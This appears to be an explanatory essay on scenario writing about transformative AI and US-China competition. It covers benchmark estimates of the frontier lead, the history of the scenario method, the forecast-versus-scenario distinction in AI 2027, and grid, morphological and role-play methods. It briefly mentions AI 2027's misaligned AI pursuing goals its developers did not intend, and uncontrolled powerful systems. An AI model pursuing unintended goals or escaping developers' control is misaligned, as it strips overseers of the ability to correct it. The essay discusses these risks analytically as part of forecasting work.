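# Scenarios about transformative AI and the fair modelling of rival nations

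## Background on transformative AI, the two leading countries and the use of scenarios

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and on power would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy brought the term into use in 2016. It defines AI by its consequences, so people can use it without first settling whether a machine thinks. Since nobody has lived through such a change, much of the writing about it takes the form of scenarios, which are connected accounts of how events could unfold from stated assumptions. One of them, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, sketches trajectories to 2036 in a world where the United States and China compete to build human-level AI. Its author assumes an American lead and says in one sentence that the choice is not meant to be jingoistic, alarmist or xenophobic.

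Jingoism is the aggressive favouring of one's own nation, and alarmism is presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. An author who disclaims both recognises that a scenario can have these faults. What can a scenario tell us about the future if its author does not say that it will happen? Is the disclaimer enough to make it fair to the country that comes second? The answer depends partly on how the two countries compare and what keeps one ahead.

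### Computing power, export controls and distillation

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and people in the field call the capacity to do it compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly 66 trillion trillion operations, though it labels this estimate speculative. For Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released almost six months later, in January 2026, the group estimates about 5.8 trillion trillion, or one eleventh as much. Yet the two models have similar scores on Epoch AI's index of capability, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Compute also limits what a laboratory can do after training, because answering users and experimenting with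 new methods both use it.

Nvidia in California designs most of the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce took advantage of this concentration to impose export controls, which required sellers to get a licence before supplying China with the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. The US government has since both tightened and relaxed the controls. American officials justify them by pointing to AI's military uses, while Chinese officials regard them as an attempt to hold back China's development.

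According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese firms responded by concentrating on dozens of open models built on less advanced technology. These are usually open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Chips made in China fill part of the gap, but Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, explains in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers spend more time adapting their models to each.

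Distillation is another way to economise. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. This is cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers, and companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, faster versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also cites analysts who think this only partly explains the narrowing gap and point to gains in efficiency.

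How much of China's AI capability derives from the United States is unsettled, and the answer matters for any scenario that runs years ahead. A December 2026 post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown component (domestic compute, talent and data) and a component derived from the United States (including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation). A follower that learned mostly from the leader's outputs could stay close behind but would struggle to overtake. If the follower's progress is mostly homegrown, neither a crackdown on copying nor a slowdown by the leader would hold it back for long.

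### The frontier lead in late 2026

Stories about AI rivalry usually focus on the United States and China because these two countries produce most of the leading models. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index figures of 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. It also reports that the United States leads in private investment and China in scientific publications and robots.

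The frontier lead is the time by which one country's best AI models are ahead of another's. To estimate it, evaluators test models from both countries on the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and combine the results on one scale. They then find how long ago the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's newest.

This method puts the United States some months ahead. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from about the end of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, has more recent results. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier. The lag was shorter for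 the next model it assessed, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months, and about level in cyber tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of four months.

In the newest test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models on simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model released in October matched an American one released in June. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held.

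Other estimates are quite different. Stanford's index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, the state-owned China Daily reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence saw a gap of about 3 per cent, and quoted a Tsinghua University dean who put it at two to three months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. By contrast, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

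Much of the disagreement comes from what people measure. A gap in test scores does not convert into a length of time, and once strong models answer almost everything correctly, a wide difference in ability can appear as a gap of only a point or two. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0.

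PortBench is also a private test. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in training data, and developers have a strong incentive to tune their models to tests that customers will look at. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones but only four to six on the public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whereas CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which runs the export controls. However, CAISI published its set-up in detail and reproduced Z.ai's results on two public tests before relying on its own measurements.

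The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 came third among the companies' flagship models on one widely used general ranking, and the analyst Nathan Lambert thought it had cut a debated lag of six to nine months to perhaps three to five (*Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Interconnects). When the American and British institutes tested the model's hacking ability that month, it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

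Estimates of the American lead also depend on when they are made. The lead shrinks when a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model and grows again with the next American release, so an estimate made in the week of a launch will favour the country that launched. By early December, Moonshot's successor model, K3.1 Pro, trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a general index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Averages over several months are steadier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the gap between open and closed models at four months since January, slightly more than the three they had found in October 2025. This gap can stand in for the one between China and the United States only because Chinese companies make most of the best open models.

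A reasonable reading of the 2026 tests whose results can be converted into time is that the United States leads by four to eight months. This estimate covers only models that evaluators could access, and laboratories in either country may have better ones that they have not released. An author writing today has evidence for starting a story with a modest American lead, but the tests do not show whether that lead would last until the year in which the story is set. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the size of the current lead is the wrong thing to ask about if the United States might deliberately slow down. The important question is then how the gap would change during the slowdown, which no benchmark measures.

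### Where the scenario method came from

Planners had faced this kind of difficulty in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Two nuclear-armed sides had never fought a war, so Kahn and his colleagues had no record from which to calculate how one would start or end. Instead, they wrote out possible sequences of events, which they called scenarios, the film industry's term for plot outlines.

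Kahn gave his best-known definition later, in *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener. They define scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" constructed to focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points". Scenarios are meant to show how a given situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The definition does not require the sequence to be likely. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn had already answered the complaint that a scenario may be so unrealistic that it misleads people, saying that the analyst does not use it to predict.

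James Newman called Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* "a moral tract on mass murder" in a 1961 review in *Scientific American*. He worried that planning a catastrophe in calm detail makes it easier to contemplate, and people still raise a similar objection to scenarios about an AI race.

Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the scenario method into business and described the work in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Around 1970, the oil industry planned using forecasts that assumed demand would keep growing and cheap oil would keep meeting it. Wack objected that forecasts are right often enough for managers to trust them, but fail when a great change comes and a warning would be most useful.

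His first set of scenarios combined uncertainties that everybody already knew about, and managers could do nothing with it. For the next round, his team looked at the oil-exporting countries one by one and asked what each government would want to do. Several had huge reserves and small populations, and already earned more than they could usefully spend. For them, oil in the ground was a better investment than money in the bank, so they had good reason to limit production, and prices would have to rise. Shell's planners reached this conclusion by considering the exporters' interests, which ordinary forecasts had left out. They presented it to the company's top managers in 1972 and expected prices to jump around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The jump came in October 1973, with war in the Middle East and an Arab oil embargo, and within a few months the price had roughly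 quadrupled.

Wack did not count this as a successful prediction, and the date was wrong. For him, scenarios were meant to change how managers pictured the world, so that they would recognise events as they arrived and act sooner. To do this, planners have to separate what is already bound to happen from what is still uncertain. Wack gave the example of the Ganges, where heavy monsoon rain in the upper basin is certain to cause a flood downstream some days later. The Shell story is now the standard example used to promote scenario planning. But much of it rests on Wack's own account, and one famous success is weak evidence of how often scenario exercises help.

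Several recent works apply the method to AI. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows one detailed path from the AI agents of that year to late 2027, where it splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. In both, developers go on to build machines far more capable than people. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what its authors think should happen and how it could work. The AI company Anthropic has published a paper that looks ahead to 2028 and to the competition between the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five futures without saying which is most likely.

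## How a scenario differs from a forecast

The five futures from the Centre for Future Generations and the single path in *AI 2027* look much alike, with dates, actors and events in order. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues called their path a best guess, so if events take another course, that counts against their work and not against the Centre's. Readers therefore have to work out what an author claimed about the future before judging whether the author was right.

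### Six ways to write about the future

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that people can score afterwards. Anthropic made one in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Many people would call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical researcher worked out what would have to happen for the prediction to come true. Most forecasters are less definite. If they give an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, this alone does not prove them wrong, because three in ten such events should not happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The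 AI Digest, for example, surveyed people on how AI would progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses their answers.

A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then probably B". Readers can test it only in cases where A happens, by checking whether B follows about as often as the forecaster said. If A never happens, they can still dispute the reasoning that leads from A to B.

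An exploratory scenario describes a possible future without claiming that it is the most likely one, and it is usually part of a set. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, recommends such sets because forecasting has a poor record on AI. According to one analysis, forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, people with strong forecasting records and experts on existential risk argued for months about the danger from AI without their views converging. Planners can use a set of scenarios to test how a strategy would do in several plausible futures. In one example, Convergence Analysis combines three dates for AGI (in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. At most one of the nine can come true, so a scenario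 has not failed just because it doesn't happen. It is wrong if it could not happen or if its steps do not follow from one another, and a set is wrong if it leaves out a future that the planners needed to prepare for.

A best-guess scenario is a single detailed path that its authors think is more representative of the future than any other they could write, though they do not expect every detail to come true. In the post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. By that standard, a scenario fails if main features such as the pace of progress or the order of events turn out differently. The standard is loose enough that two honest readers could disagree about whether the scenario broadly matched the events of a given year.

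A prescriptive scenario, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a course of action and describes how it could work. The plan is wrong if nobody in a position to carry it out could do so, or if carrying it out would make things worse, but not merely because governments ignore it.

Speculative fiction makes no claim about the actual future, so later events cannot prove it wrong, though a novel may contain an argument that readers can reject. People writing about the future do not always agree on whether they are writing a forecast or fiction. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun about a writing workshop he attended at AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. The organisers asked everyone for a story about the future. Some people wrote timelines with dates, and others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035.

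### Dropping the "if"

Most misreadings of scenarios begin when a reader ignores a condition. Let A be "the US has a 12-month lead" and B be "the US slows down to work on safety". Suppose that A has a probability of 20 per cent, and that B has a probability of 60 per cent if A holds and 5 per cent if it does not. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The probability of both the lead and a slowdown is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Adding the probability of a slowdown without the lead, 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, gives an overall slowdown probability of 0.16.

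| Claim | In symbols | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| If the US has a 12-month lead, it slows down | P(B given A) | 60% |
| The US slows down | P(B) | 16% |
| The US has a 12-month lead and slows down | P(A and B) | 12% |
| The US could have a 12-month lead and slow down | P(A and B) > 0 | anything above zero |

An author with these beliefs can honestly write, "If the US has a 12-month lead, it will probably slow down." A reader who reports that the author expects a slowdown has dropped the "if", because the author thinks a slowdown has only a 16 per cent chance of happening. It is also a mistake to object that the United States will never lead by 12 months, since the author thinks such a lead is unlikely too. Tests in 2026 suggest a lead of four to eight months.

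We cannot tell from the conditional claim alone whether to expect a slowdown. If we keep the 60 and 5 per cent, the probability of a slowdown is about 55 per cent when the probability of the lead is 90 per cent, but only about 6 per cent when the probability of the lead is 1 per cent. The claim that the lead and the slowdown could both happen is weaker still, since it is true whether their joint probability is 12 per cent or one in a million.

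Readers can also confuse a conditional probability with its reverse. In the example, the probability that the US slows down, given that it has the lead, is 60 per cent, while the probability that it has the lead, given that it slows down, is 0.12 ÷ 0.16, or 75 per cent. Neither figure shows that the lead would cause the slowdown, which matters when someone uses the conditional to argue that the US should extend its lead. A careful government might both guard its laboratories' secrets, which lengthens the lead, and insist on safety work. Lengthening the lead by some other means might then not make a slowdown more likely.

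One dispute about *AI 2027* involved such a condition. In the scenario, the leading AI company has revenue of $140 billion in 2027. The critic who wrote *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, found this implausible because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. A contributor to the scenario replied that the figure was conditional on AI agents as capable as those in the story, and that with such agents $140 billion might even be too low. The contributor agreed that it would be a bad unconditional median forecast. But the critic had already granted the capable agents, and was objecting that large companies buy software slowly and that a big sale often takes longer to close than the leading company's lead of three to nine months. Once both sides had stated the condition, they still disagreed about how likely the revenue was given such agents, and evidence about how companies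 buy software could help to settle that.

### What kind of work *AI 2027* is

The introduction to *AI 2027* presents the story as "our best guess", not as a recommendation, and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The scenario is meant to be checked, in the hope that concrete predictions will "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

The AI 2027 team does not endorse every part of its scenario equally. For the period up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, AI already speeds up AI research in early 2026, but the effects on the timeline become large only in 2027. For that year, the team gives roughly its median guess at the pace and thinks progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Some details are included only because a story needs them. For example, J.D. Vance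 wins the 2028 presidential election in the scenario, but Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was not arguing that Vance would win, or even run. Kokotajlo put the probability of "literally this scenario" at "extremely small".

A best-guess scenario should include some unlikely events. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, explained why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose that each month there is a 3 per cent chance of something very strange happening. An author who always picks the likeliest outcome will write a story with no strange events. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one within two years is about 52 per cent. A story that includes a surprise would therefore be more representative than one without, even though any particular surprise is improbable. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises.

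The date in the title has caused the most confusion. The mode of a distribution is its single likeliest value, and the median is the point with half the probability on either side. They come apart when a distribution is skewed, as it often is for inventions, which cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. Here is another invented example, for the year in which some AI milestone arrives:

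| Year | Probability of arriving in that year | Probability of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8% | 75% |
| 2032 or later, with no single year above 5% | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Someone who believes these numbers can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for the milestone while also thinking there is a 70 per cent chance that it will come later.

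When drafting of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and by then Lifland's median was 2031. In the discussion of *Comments on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was still roughly the modal year in all the authors' forecasts for the first major milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They all gave it at least about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then. He added that moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of work, and that 2027 seemed about as justified as 2028. The critic thought it "very odd" to name a warning after a year by which its authors did not expect the danger to have arrived, because people would dismiss the warning just before they needed it.

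A scenario has to be set in some year, and the modal year, the one judged most likely, is a defensible choice. But most people who see a year in a title will take it as the date by which the author expects the event to happen. On 22 November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its introduction explaining that its writers did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

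Despite the note, another misunderstanding arose around the turn of the year, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticises the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others for comparing the old mode, 2027, with new medians. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, so counting from 2027 adds a year of delay that did not come from any change of mind. The project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently, so the newspapers were not wholly to blame. By the middle of 2026 the team's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

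The two endings are also different kinds of claim. The team wrote the race ending first, working forward from what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they assumed that humans stay in control and looked for the most likely way to get there from the point where the two endings diverge. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to see what the world looks like "if we condition on success". The slowdown ending therefore describes what people probably did if things went well, which doesn't show that things would probably go well if people did the same. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. The team also tried to write a version that allowed much more time for safety work, but could not find realistic geopolitical assumptions for it.

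Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* "an exercise in hope" in *Thoughts on AI 2027* and wanted it labelled as one. *AI 2027* includes a note that the ending "is not a recommendation". The note keeps readers from taking the ending as prescriptive, but it does not address Harms's complaint, which was about how likely the ending is.

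Some of the publicity was also less careful than the introduction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, presented it as a forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He summarised the plot as what "we think" will happen, up to superintelligence by early 2028, although he added that the team did not expect to be as lucky as Kokotajlo had been with an earlier scenario. Readers who first met the work there had some reason to take the whole story as a prediction.

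### Whether such forecasts are advocacy

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised AI 2027 as a thriller but objected that it was fiction crafted "to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations.

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. He and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen, and Alexander's rewriting changed the style but not the events. This distinction by purpose is reasonable, but readers cannot inspect an author's purpose. They can check whether the author has given dates and numbers that could turn out wrong, as *AI 2027* often does.

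In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, a researcher on the social effects of AI, make the broader criticism that the scenario sends readers mixed signals. Its authors present their forecasting credentials and research, which invites readers to trust the story, but then say they are not attached to this particular scenario. Dai and Huang add that the smooth narrative makes it hard to see which claims rest on which piece of research. Huang objects to drawing one line on a graph while admitting that the error bars are enormous, because readers will anchor on the line. Dai expects that if a predicted event fails to happen, the response will be that the general trend still held.

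Their other complaint is that the story makes the future seem inevitable: events simply unfold, and humanity's fate depends on a close vote in one committee. Huang would have liked the scenario to show where people could change the outcome, and to be published alongside policy recommendations. Kokotajlo had told her that recommendations would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default.

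Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further. In Sun's summary, Recht holds that forecasts and expert surveys mix empirical claims with advocacy, because the people who frame them always do so to advance their own goals. Lifland gave this view some support when he told AXRP that he and his co-authors chose to write a scenario partly because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

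The objection does not show that any particular claim is false, because someone who wants the public to worry about AI may still be right about computing power in 2027, and others can check the figure. The objection is stronger against choices that data cannot settle, such as which path to tell in full and which decisions to treat as turning points. Dai and Huang themselves concede that a long scenario at least gives readers a pathway, unlike a probability on a prediction market.

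### What a disclaimer protects

"This is a scenario, not a prediction" is a fair answer to one criticism, that the events are unlikely. An author who explores what would follow from a 12-month American lead does not have to show that the lead will exist. Kokotajlo's team cannot use this answer for its main claims, because it set out to be accurate. The team can use it for incidental details like the Vance presidency, if readers can tell which details are incidental. In 2026 Lifland said the team had tried to be accurate about the timeline, the AI's misalignment (its pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) and the government's involvement. Publishing a list like that with the story would have been the best reply to Dai's worry about excuses after the event.

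Other criticisms still apply despite the disclaimer. A story that opens in the present can describe the present falsely. Its steps may not follow, as the critic argued about revenue even after granting the story's premise. It may also leave out an outcome at least as plausible as the one it describes, which matters more when the work offers only one path.

The disclaimer also fails when the author asks people to act. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage, but only if the events in the scenario happen. If their probability is 12 per cent, the expected benefit is $12 billion, which exceeds the cost, but at 1 per cent it is only $1 billion. An author who recommends the policy on these grounds must therefore argue that the events are reasonably likely, not just possible.

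The 2022 LessWrong post assumes an American lead, which needs no defence as a prediction. But how the Chinese government behaves in the story, and why, depends on beliefs about a real government, and critics can test those beliefs against existing evidence.

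## How scenarios about AI are built

Authors bring their beliefs about a foreign government into a scenario when they decide which events to vary, which to keep the same and whose reactions to imagine. Some authors write one story from start to finish. Others combine the possible answers to a few questions, or ask people to play the rival parties and record what they do. Governments use all of these methods, but they want scenarios for testing policies, and this affects which futures they write up.

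### A single path

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

This method forces authors to deal with the consequences of what they have already written. In the story, an American company trains a model to write code and browse the web, and the same training makes it good at hacking. The model also speeds up the company's research by half, so its weights become worth stealing, and Chinese intelligence plans a theft. Someone who extended each trend separately might never have connected coding skill with espionage. The team gives this as a main reason for writing a complete scenario.

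The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out what companies and governments would do. More than 100 people commented on the work, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI research. Kokotajlo had already written a less elaborate scenario in August 2021, in which he foresaw sweeping export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million.

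The main limitation of following a single path is that it leaves out the alternatives. The slowdown ending, which the team wrote second, starts from roughly the same premises as the race ending, including the same American lead and fast progress. Neither shows what would happen if AI research stalled in 2026, or if a Chinese company were ahead when the crisis came. Reviewers can correct a draft's details, but they are less likely to propose a different scenario because they are commenting on the one they were given. The team tried to compensate by inviting others to write competing scenarios and planning to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

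### Grids with two or three questions

An author who wants to describe several futures can begin with questions instead of events, as Convergence Analysis did for its nine scenarios. The simplest grid uses two questions with two possible answers each, which gives four combinations. For scenarios about AI in 2032, an author might ask whether AI progress speeds up or slows down, and whether Chinese companies can get enough advanced chips.

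| | Chinese companies get enough chips | Chinese companies stay short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress speeds up** | Both countries build extremely powerful AI within weeks of each other, and neither dares to pause. | American companies pull far ahead, and Beijing looks for ways to stop them. |
| **Progress slows down** | Chinese companies draw level and win most new customers on price. | American companies keep a small lead that few customers notice. |

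The columns in this grid differ only in China's supply of chips. A reader could easily conclude that China is the country to watch and that export controls are the policy to argue about. The grid could keep the first uncertainty but replace the second with whether American companies sell their best models abroad.

| | American companies sell their best models abroad | American companies keep their best models at home |
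|---|---|---|
| **Progress speeds up** | Most countries run their economies on a few American systems and worry about losing access. | Even American allies fall behind, and some of them ask China for help. |
| **Progress slows down** | Buyers everywhere can choose between American and Chinese models of similar quality. | Chinese models become standard in much of the world because they are available. |

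Americans now make the decisions that matter, and China has a minor role as a supplier. If the second question were whether developers can control what they build, nationality would hardly matter in half of the cells, since a powerful system that nobody controls is dangerous wherever it comes from. All three grids could describe the same real situation. But an author still has to settle everything that is not on an axis, usually by giving it the same value in every cell, and nothing then reminds readers that it was uncertain.

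OpenAI published a grid of this kind in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, where Sam Brannen of its Intelligence and Investigations team describes four futures that could develop over two years, depending on computing capacity and AI adoption. According to DataFunTalk, in *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, both axes measure the United States, one by its computing capacity relative to others' and the other by how widely its AI spreads.

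| | US computing capacity falls short | US computing capacity grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **US adoption is high** | "The US Standard": trust and alliances keep American companies ahead around the world. | "America's AI Century": the US has a commanding lead in both models and adoption. |
| **US adoption is low** | "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics": China leads in chips, models and adoption. | "China's AI+ World": cheaper and more adaptable Chinese models win over more and more countries. |

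The United States comes out ahead in both cells of the top row and China in both cells of the bottom row, so computing capacity affects how a country wins but not which country wins. Adoption appears to matter more largely because of the choice of axis. Brannen holds that a global leader must win over consumers, companies and governments, so an axis for the spread of American AI is nearly an axis for American victory. Each cell also has a national winner, which excludes futures in which the two countries cooperate or an accident harms them both. OpenAI sells AI and needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in readers thinking that the adoption of American AI and American computing capacity matter most.

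Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. The questions are whether progress will continue to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using and spreading what already exists. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government.

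Sullivan and Feldman work out what the United States should do in each of the eight worlds. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0" and should tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off and copying is easy, and China is still racing, the contest is mainly over whose systems other countries adopt. Export controls would then help less, and in extreme cases they could harm the American side. Two people may therefore disagree about export controls only because they disagree about which world they live in.

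To use the essay's grid, policymakers pick the world they think most likely and test each proposal against it. They then look at the worst worlds and ask which policies would still work there, which they could reverse and which would do damage. The essay leaves readers to decide which world is most likely.

In OpenAI's diagram, the United States varies. Sullivan and Feldman put China's strategy on an axis and keep the American aim fixed, because their definition of success includes extending American advantages over China. This is reasonable in advice to the US government, which can choose its own strategy but has to guess at China's. A Chinese planner using the same method would presumably put American strategy on the axis.

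The paper acknowledges that its three questions are connected. American export controls affect how hard it is to catch up, and whether Beijing chooses to race will depend partly on its own answers to the first two questions. The paper also leaves out whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous, and suggests adding that as an axis if superintelligence comes within reach. That is late to add it, because the answer could determine whether winning the race is worth anything.

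### Morphological analysis

Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible scenarios, so nine questions give 512, more than anyone would read. Morphological analysis reduces this number. Analysts list the parameters that matter, form every combination of their values, discard the inconsistent combinations, and group the rest into a few types.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used this method to develop five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend heavily on what AI can do, and they dropped public backlash because it matters mostly through its effect on other parameters. One parameter they kept is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and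 regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous models. A third is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

The team then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out a state-backed arms race between the United States and China in any world where AI cannot speed up AI research, since AI would probably not become a national security priority without such gains. This rule fixes two of the nine parameters, so it alone eliminates a quarter of the 512 combinations. The rule is questionable because governments might start an arms race if they expect AI to speed up research, even if it never does. CFG counts it as an arms race if both governments launch big projects, of more than $10 billion for instance, to outpace each other.

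CFG also assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the American lead over China was less than a year. This is correct if the front-runner is American. If the front-runner is Chinese, both can be true, because the United States is then behind and its lead is less than a year. Read literally, the assumption excludes a Chinese lead of a year or more, although CFG gives no argument that such a lead is impossible. But CFG did respond to the release of strong models by DeepSeek and Alibaba, adding an ending in which advanced development is spread across more of the world.

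The CFG team also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist but are not misused on a large scale. It considered these scenarios plausible but thought that ones with misuse would be more relevant to policymakers.

Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the stories. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of division. The published scenario has both endings. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry, but its reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it used *AI 2027*'s projections as an upper bound for its own estimates of computing power. Any agreement between the two works about how fast computing power could grow is therefore not independent confirmation.

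### Role-play

In a grid, the author decides what each government does, whereas in a role-play other people decide and may do something the author would not have thought of. Intelligence Rising is a game about AI competition that researchers from Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

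The players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams represent the American and Chinese governments, and the other two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which it can word as it likes, and decides which technologies to research. The technologies form a tree, where basic advances unlock later ones. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. With only two actions per turn, a government that uses one on an election has little attention left for AI. The top of the tree is AI as transformative as the steam engine or farming, and when a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is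 safe.

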